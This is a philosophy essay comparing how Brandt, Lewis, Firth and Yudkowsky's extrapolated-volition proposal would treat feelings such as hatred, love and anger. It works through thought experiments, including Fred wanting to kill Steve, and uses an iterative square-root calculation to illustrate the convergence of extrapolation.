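According to the chapter, the therapy mostly changes odd associations from childhood, formed when two things happened together and the child extended the connection to anything similar. Suppose a dog bites Mary when she is four, and she hates dogs for the next thirty years. By repeatedly thinking about harmless dogs, she may learn to distinguish them from the one that bit her. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The objection seems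 right, because a desire can persist however many facts a person considers, just because it is deeply ingrained. If Mary's hatred of dogs were too deep for the therapy to change, Brandt would have to call it rational.

The test can also remove desires that people have good reason to keep. Suppose Steve wants to give his sister a kidney. He repeatedly pictures the surgeon cutting him open, and eventually he no longer wants to donate, although everything he pictured was true. Brandt can reply that Steve must picture his sister's illness just as vividly, but an incision is much easier to picture than the twenty extra years she might live, and it's hard to picture a small risk as small. Brandt also can't dismiss the incision as irrelevant, since he counts any fact that changes the desire as relevant. He could say that some true facts change desires in the wrong way, but he would then need a standard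 for the right way, and the reflection would no longer be value-free.

Brandt also thought that people who had undergone the therapy would choose to live in a society with a utilitarian moral code. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that they would choose this mainly because of benevolence they had independently of the therapy. If so, Brandt's test has a gap like the one in Firth's theory, where an observer can know everything about a patient's pain and remain unmoved.

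### Desires that people want to have

Someone can also object to one of their own desires without having any facts wrong. A heroin addict may know exactly what the drug does, want it badly, and wish he didn't want it. Philosophers call this wish a higher-order desire, meaning a desire about another desire. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) describes Harry Frankfurt's influential account, on which a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it, wants it to move her to act, and is satisfied with this higher-order desire. Being satisfied with it means having no aversion to it at any higher level.

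David Lewis combined higher-order desires with something like Brandt's vivid reflection. Lewis (1999, first published in 1989) writes in *Dispositional theories of value*, "Roughly, values are what we are disposed to value." More exactly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and that the ideal conditions involve being fully acquainted with it in imagination.

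Suppose Anna wonders whether a solitary life is valuable. She should imagine one as fully as she can, including the silent evenings and the long free mornings, and see whether she wants to want it. She might find that she longs for such a life but wishes she didn't, because she thinks she would only be hiding from people. Then she desires solitude without valuing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* notes that the higher-order desire also has to be intrinsic. If a millionaire offered to pay Anna for wanting to be alone, she might well want to want it for the money, but this wouldn't show that she valued solitude.

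Lewis called his view "subjectivism with bells and whistles". He hoped that people were similar enough to share many values, but Nolan points out that in the extreme case, a person who calls something valuable may be speaking only for himself. The theory also connects value with motivation, though rather loosely. An addict who values sobriety wants to want it, but he will pursue it only if his ordinary desires match.

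*Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008) raises a problem for the idea that an addict wants to lose his craving because he wants to be healthy. His desire for heroin is stronger than his desire for health, and his desire for health gets in the way of his taking heroin. By the same reasoning, he should want even more to stop caring about his health. The stronger desire would win at every level. Lewis avoids this result by making the higher-order desire intrinsic, so that it doesn't get its strength from the addict's other desires. But it may then seem a brute fact that the addict has this desire, and the theory needs an explanation of why it should have more authority than the craving.

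### Fred wants to kill Steve

Yudkowsky illustrates the appeal to a person's own wishes with a case in which Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. Yudkowsky then supposes that we can look inside Fred's mind, where we find the following:

- Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
- He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will eventually learn that such beings are a myth, but his wish to stop hating will only grow stronger.
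- He wants Steve dead because he hates him, and his talk of protecting other people is a rationalisation.
- If his hatred faded, he would reject the plan and be horrified at his earlier self.

Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He counts this as a medium-distance extrapolation, meaning that Fred would need a good deal of education and argument before he found it obvious. If people could routinely edit their own minds, Yudkowsky thinks, the case would seem as simple as the one about the diamond. Fred would remove his hatred and regret having wanted Steve dead, much as he regrets having asked for the wrong box. (Yudkowsky would refuse to kill Steve in any case. He is asking only whether killing Steve would help Fred.)

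The last finding on the list proves little without the others, because people would give up most of their plans if they lost the feelings behind them. If Anna stopped loving her son, she would probably stop saving for his education, but this doesn't count against her love. Fred's predicted change of mind matters because he already wants to be rid of his hatred.

Firth's test also excludes the hatred, but without considering Fred's hopes. Fred hates Steve in particular, so an ideal observer cannot share the feeling. If Fred had been telling the truth about his motive, he would have been just as eager to stop Tom from hurting people, and an observer could have shared that concern. It doesn't follow that the observer would disapprove of the murder, because Firth's definition only removes feelings, and to disapprove, the observer must care whether people live or die.

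The result of Brandt's test depends on how Fred came to hate Steve. If Steve's voice reminds Fred of a man who used to beat him, the therapy might well cure Fred's hatred. But if Steve burned down Fred's house and laughed about it, vividly picturing the fire every evening could make the hatred worse. Fred's belief that hatred never justifies killing matters in the therapy only if thinking about it happens to weaken his desire to kill Steve.

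Lewis's theory probably leads to the same conclusion as Yudkowsky's here, since Fred wants to stop wanting Steve dead. But Lewis would have Fred imagine the murder fully before we ask what he wants to want. Imagining it might revolt him, or it might satisfy him so much that he no longer wants to lose the desire.

### Pride, love and anger

Now suppose that Fred is proud of his hatred. Steve's grandfather cheated Fred's grandfather, and Fred thinks only a weakling would let the feud die. We can compare Fred's hatred with Anna's love for her son and Mary's anger at Steve for cheating his workers out of their wages.

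| Feeling | Could Firth's observer have it? | Would it survive Brandt's therapy? | Would Yudkowsky include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred's hatred, which he hopes to outgrow | No | It depends on its history | No |
| Fred's hatred, which he is proud of | No | It depends on its history | Yes, if he is still proud of it when he knows more |
| Anna's love for her son | No | Probably | Yes, if she wants it included |
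| Mary's anger about the wages | Yes, if she would be as angry with anyone else | Probably, though repetition may dull it | Yes, unless she wants to be free of anger |

The verdicts differ because Firth considers what a feeling is about, Brandt considers whether it persists when the person is better informed, and Yudkowsky considers what the person who has it thinks of it. A feeling can easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

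Fred's pride creates the most trouble for Yudkowsky. Fred might soften if he learned that nobody cheated anybody, or if he had grown up with Steve's family. But if he knows the whole story and is still proud, his own wishes give the machine no reason to leave out his hatred, and Steve's safety depends on what everybody else wants. Lewis's theory has a similar problem, because Steve's death could be a value for Fred even if hardly anyone else would value it.

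Firth's test gives the better answer here, since the observer cannot hate Steve as such, however proud Fred is. But Fred could defend the feud with a general principle, such as "everyone should hate the descendants of people who cheated their family." Firth's definition doesn't rule out an observer who approves of that principle.

Some people also reject feelings that they would do better to keep. Another Fred might pity Steve but wish he were hard enough to kill him. Following that wish would mean ignoring his pity and endorsing the murder. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe 2024) begins with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Knobe then reverses the case and denies that second-order desires are what matters. The Fred who pities Steve supports this, because most people would probably see his pity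 as the better part of him even though he wants to lose it. This suggests that we side with the Fred who hopes to outgrow his hatred partly because we already think hatred is worse than pity.

Anna would probably still love her son if she knew the facts. She may realise that she would have loved a different child just as much if the hospital had given her one, but her love doesn't depend on thinking her son is better than other children. Firth's observer can approve of her love without being able to feel it.

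In a passage that Nolan quotes, Lewis complains that ethics is already too "universalistic", and calls this "a betrayal of our particular affections". In letters from 1991, he distinguishes trying to have a quality oneself from trying to make it common. If Anna values parental love in the first way, she will try to be a loving mother. If she only wants as much parental love in the world as possible, she might neglect her son to run classes that make a hundred other parents more affectionate. Nolan thinks that Lewis's opposition to consequentialism, which bases right and wrong on the value of outcomes, may really have been opposition to the idea that everyone must promote the same values. On this reading, Anna's aim of being a loving mother to her son can matter morally without her showing that it makes the world better overall.

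Mary's anger about the wages is the only feeling in the table that Firth's observer could have. But if her religion treats all anger as a defect and she hopes to be rid of hers, Yudkowsky's procedure would leave it out. She may still want Steve to pay the workers, but that wish would lose whatever extra force her anger gave it. Brandt's therapy could also weaken her anger without showing that it was a mistake, because the thought of the unpaid wages might hardly move her by the fiftieth time.

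Anger and hatred are also easy to confuse. The Fred who hated Steve claimed to be protecting other people, and he may have believed it. All three tests therefore need better evidence about people's feelings than their own reports. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that can read minds, but he is much more cautious about human beings. He says that in everyday life we shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because we aren't good at it and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks a friend should accept that as final. (A friend could still stop the murder for Steve's sake, but he couldn't claim to be carrying out Fred's real wishes.)

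### Why not just keep compassion?

Yudkowsky would rather build in people's ability to judge their emotions than one programmer's verdict on which emotions are good. It would be simpler to tell the machine to extrapolate people's compassion and ignore their hatred, and this would also deal with the Fred who is proud of his feud. Yudkowsky responds to this proposal by asking, "whence came your decision that compassion was positive, and hate wasn't?" A human being made that decision, so the extrapolation already covers it as part of people's wish to be better.

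If compassion really is better than hatred, both methods may give the same result. But the programmer's list could be wrong in ways he hasn't noticed. He may remove Mary's anger about the wages along with hatred, or keep the kind of compassion that leads a doctor to lie to a dying patient. People who knew more and had thought longer might make a different list.

Yudkowsky also worries about who gets to write the list. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant, sincere and afraid of making a terrible mistake. He would not want them to build their own moral views into the machine, however certain they were, and he thinks the same rule should apply to him. He is even suspicious of giving more weight to the wishes of wise and kind people, because if the programmers decided who counted as wise and kind, he says, they would be taking over the world by proxy.

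Yudkowsky's procedure isn't neutral between emotions. It favors Fred's hope of outgrowing his hatred over the hatred itself, because it asks what we would want if we were "more the people we wished we were". A different programmer might have asked what people want when they are completely honest about their impulses, which would have given the hatred more weight. Yudkowsky admits something close to this when he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His choice leaves more room for correction than a list of approved emotions, because people's wishes about themselves can change as they learn. But he still has to defend it, and he can't do so just by saying that people would endorse it after extrapolation, since that assumes extrapolation is the right way to find out.

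### Does the checking ever end?

If Fred's hatred counts only when he wants it to count, we can ask whether that want counts. Perhaps he has to want to want it, and so on without end. Frankfurt's account stops this regress by requiring only that Fred be satisfied, meaning that he has no higher-order objection. But the proud Fred passes this test easily, because he doesn't object to his pride. Someone who never examines himself could pass just as easily.

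There may also be a circularity problem. Suppose the machine should follow the wishes Fred would have if he were wiser. What counts as wiser seems to depend on the judgement of a wiser Fred, but the machine can't identify a wiser Fred without already having a standard for what counts as wiser. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nonsense word, saying that you can't find out what "flongy" means by asking how you would define it if you were flongier.

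Yudkowsky's solution is to begin with the present Fred. The machine can first work out how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, because those improvements don't depend on what "wisdom" means. It then predicts what Fred would be like if he were wiser by that definition, and how that Fred would define wisdom. It repeats this until the definition stops changing. Yudkowsky compares the extrapolation to a climb that has to start in the foothills, with Fred as he is now. It can't start with an ideal Fred, because nobody knows what he is like until the extrapolation is finished.

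A calculation shows why this isn't circular. The equation x = 2/x defines x in terms of itself, so it may not seem to help anyone find x. But we can guess a value, divide 2 by the guess, and take the average of the guess and the result as our next guess:

xₙ₊₁ = ½(xₙ + 2/xₙ).

Starting from 1, we get 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142, and the numbers converge to the square root of 2. Each step uses only a number we already have.

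If we start from −1 instead, the numbers settle at about −1.4142, which satisfies the equation equally well. Fred's final standards could likewise depend on where he starts. The Fred who hopes to outgrow his hatred may become gentler at each step and approve of the result, while the proud Fred may become more devoted to the feud and approve of that. Each would be content with his own standards, so his contentment doesn't show that they are good. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions of volition may lead to different stable results, and he doesn't mind as long as the world is a nice place to live, but the proud Fred may disagree with him about what makes it nice.

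The process might also never settle. Fred might wish to be tougher when he is gentle and gentler when he is tough, so each change would undo the one before. If the procedure can't find anything that humanity coherently wants, Yudkowsky wants it to fail safely rather than force an answer.

### Who chose Firth's exclusions?

Firth has to explain why feelings about particular people are the ones to exclude. He can't say it is wrong for a judge to have favourites, because that would make his theory circular. Even if an impartial observer approved of impartial judges, that would be weak evidence for impartiality, since Fred, who is proud, also approves of people like himself.

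Firth's justification is that people already distrust judges who have favourites. So he starts from the judgements of ordinary people, with all their feelings, much like Yudkowsky. This is especially clear in a passage Campbell quotes, where Firth says he is "not inclined to think" that love and compassion necessarily make someone a better judge. Firth relies on his own sense of what good judgement requires when he leaves compassion out, as does a programmer who builds it in.

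Firth could reply that he is analysing what people mean by "right", so the way they now choose judges is the evidence he needs. That would justify his list as an account of what the word means, but if Fred's family have always trusted judges who are loyal to their own relatives, it wouldn't give them a reason to care what the observer thinks. Firth would have to say either that they misunderstand their own moral words or that they mean something else by "right". If they mean something else, then when they call the feud right and their neighbours call it wrong, the two groups may not be disagreeing.

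Firth could instead borrow Yudkowsky's method and ask which traits people would want in a judge if they knew more and had better imaginations, then ask those improved people the same question. They might keep dispassion, or decide that Firth was wrong to leave out compassion. But people who started with different ideas about judges might never agree on one list, and Firth needs a single kind of observer for everyone. He avoids this risk by fixing the traits in advance, which also keeps Fred's hatred of Steve out of the observer even if Fred is proud of it. If leaving out compassion was a mistake, though, his theory has no way to correct it.
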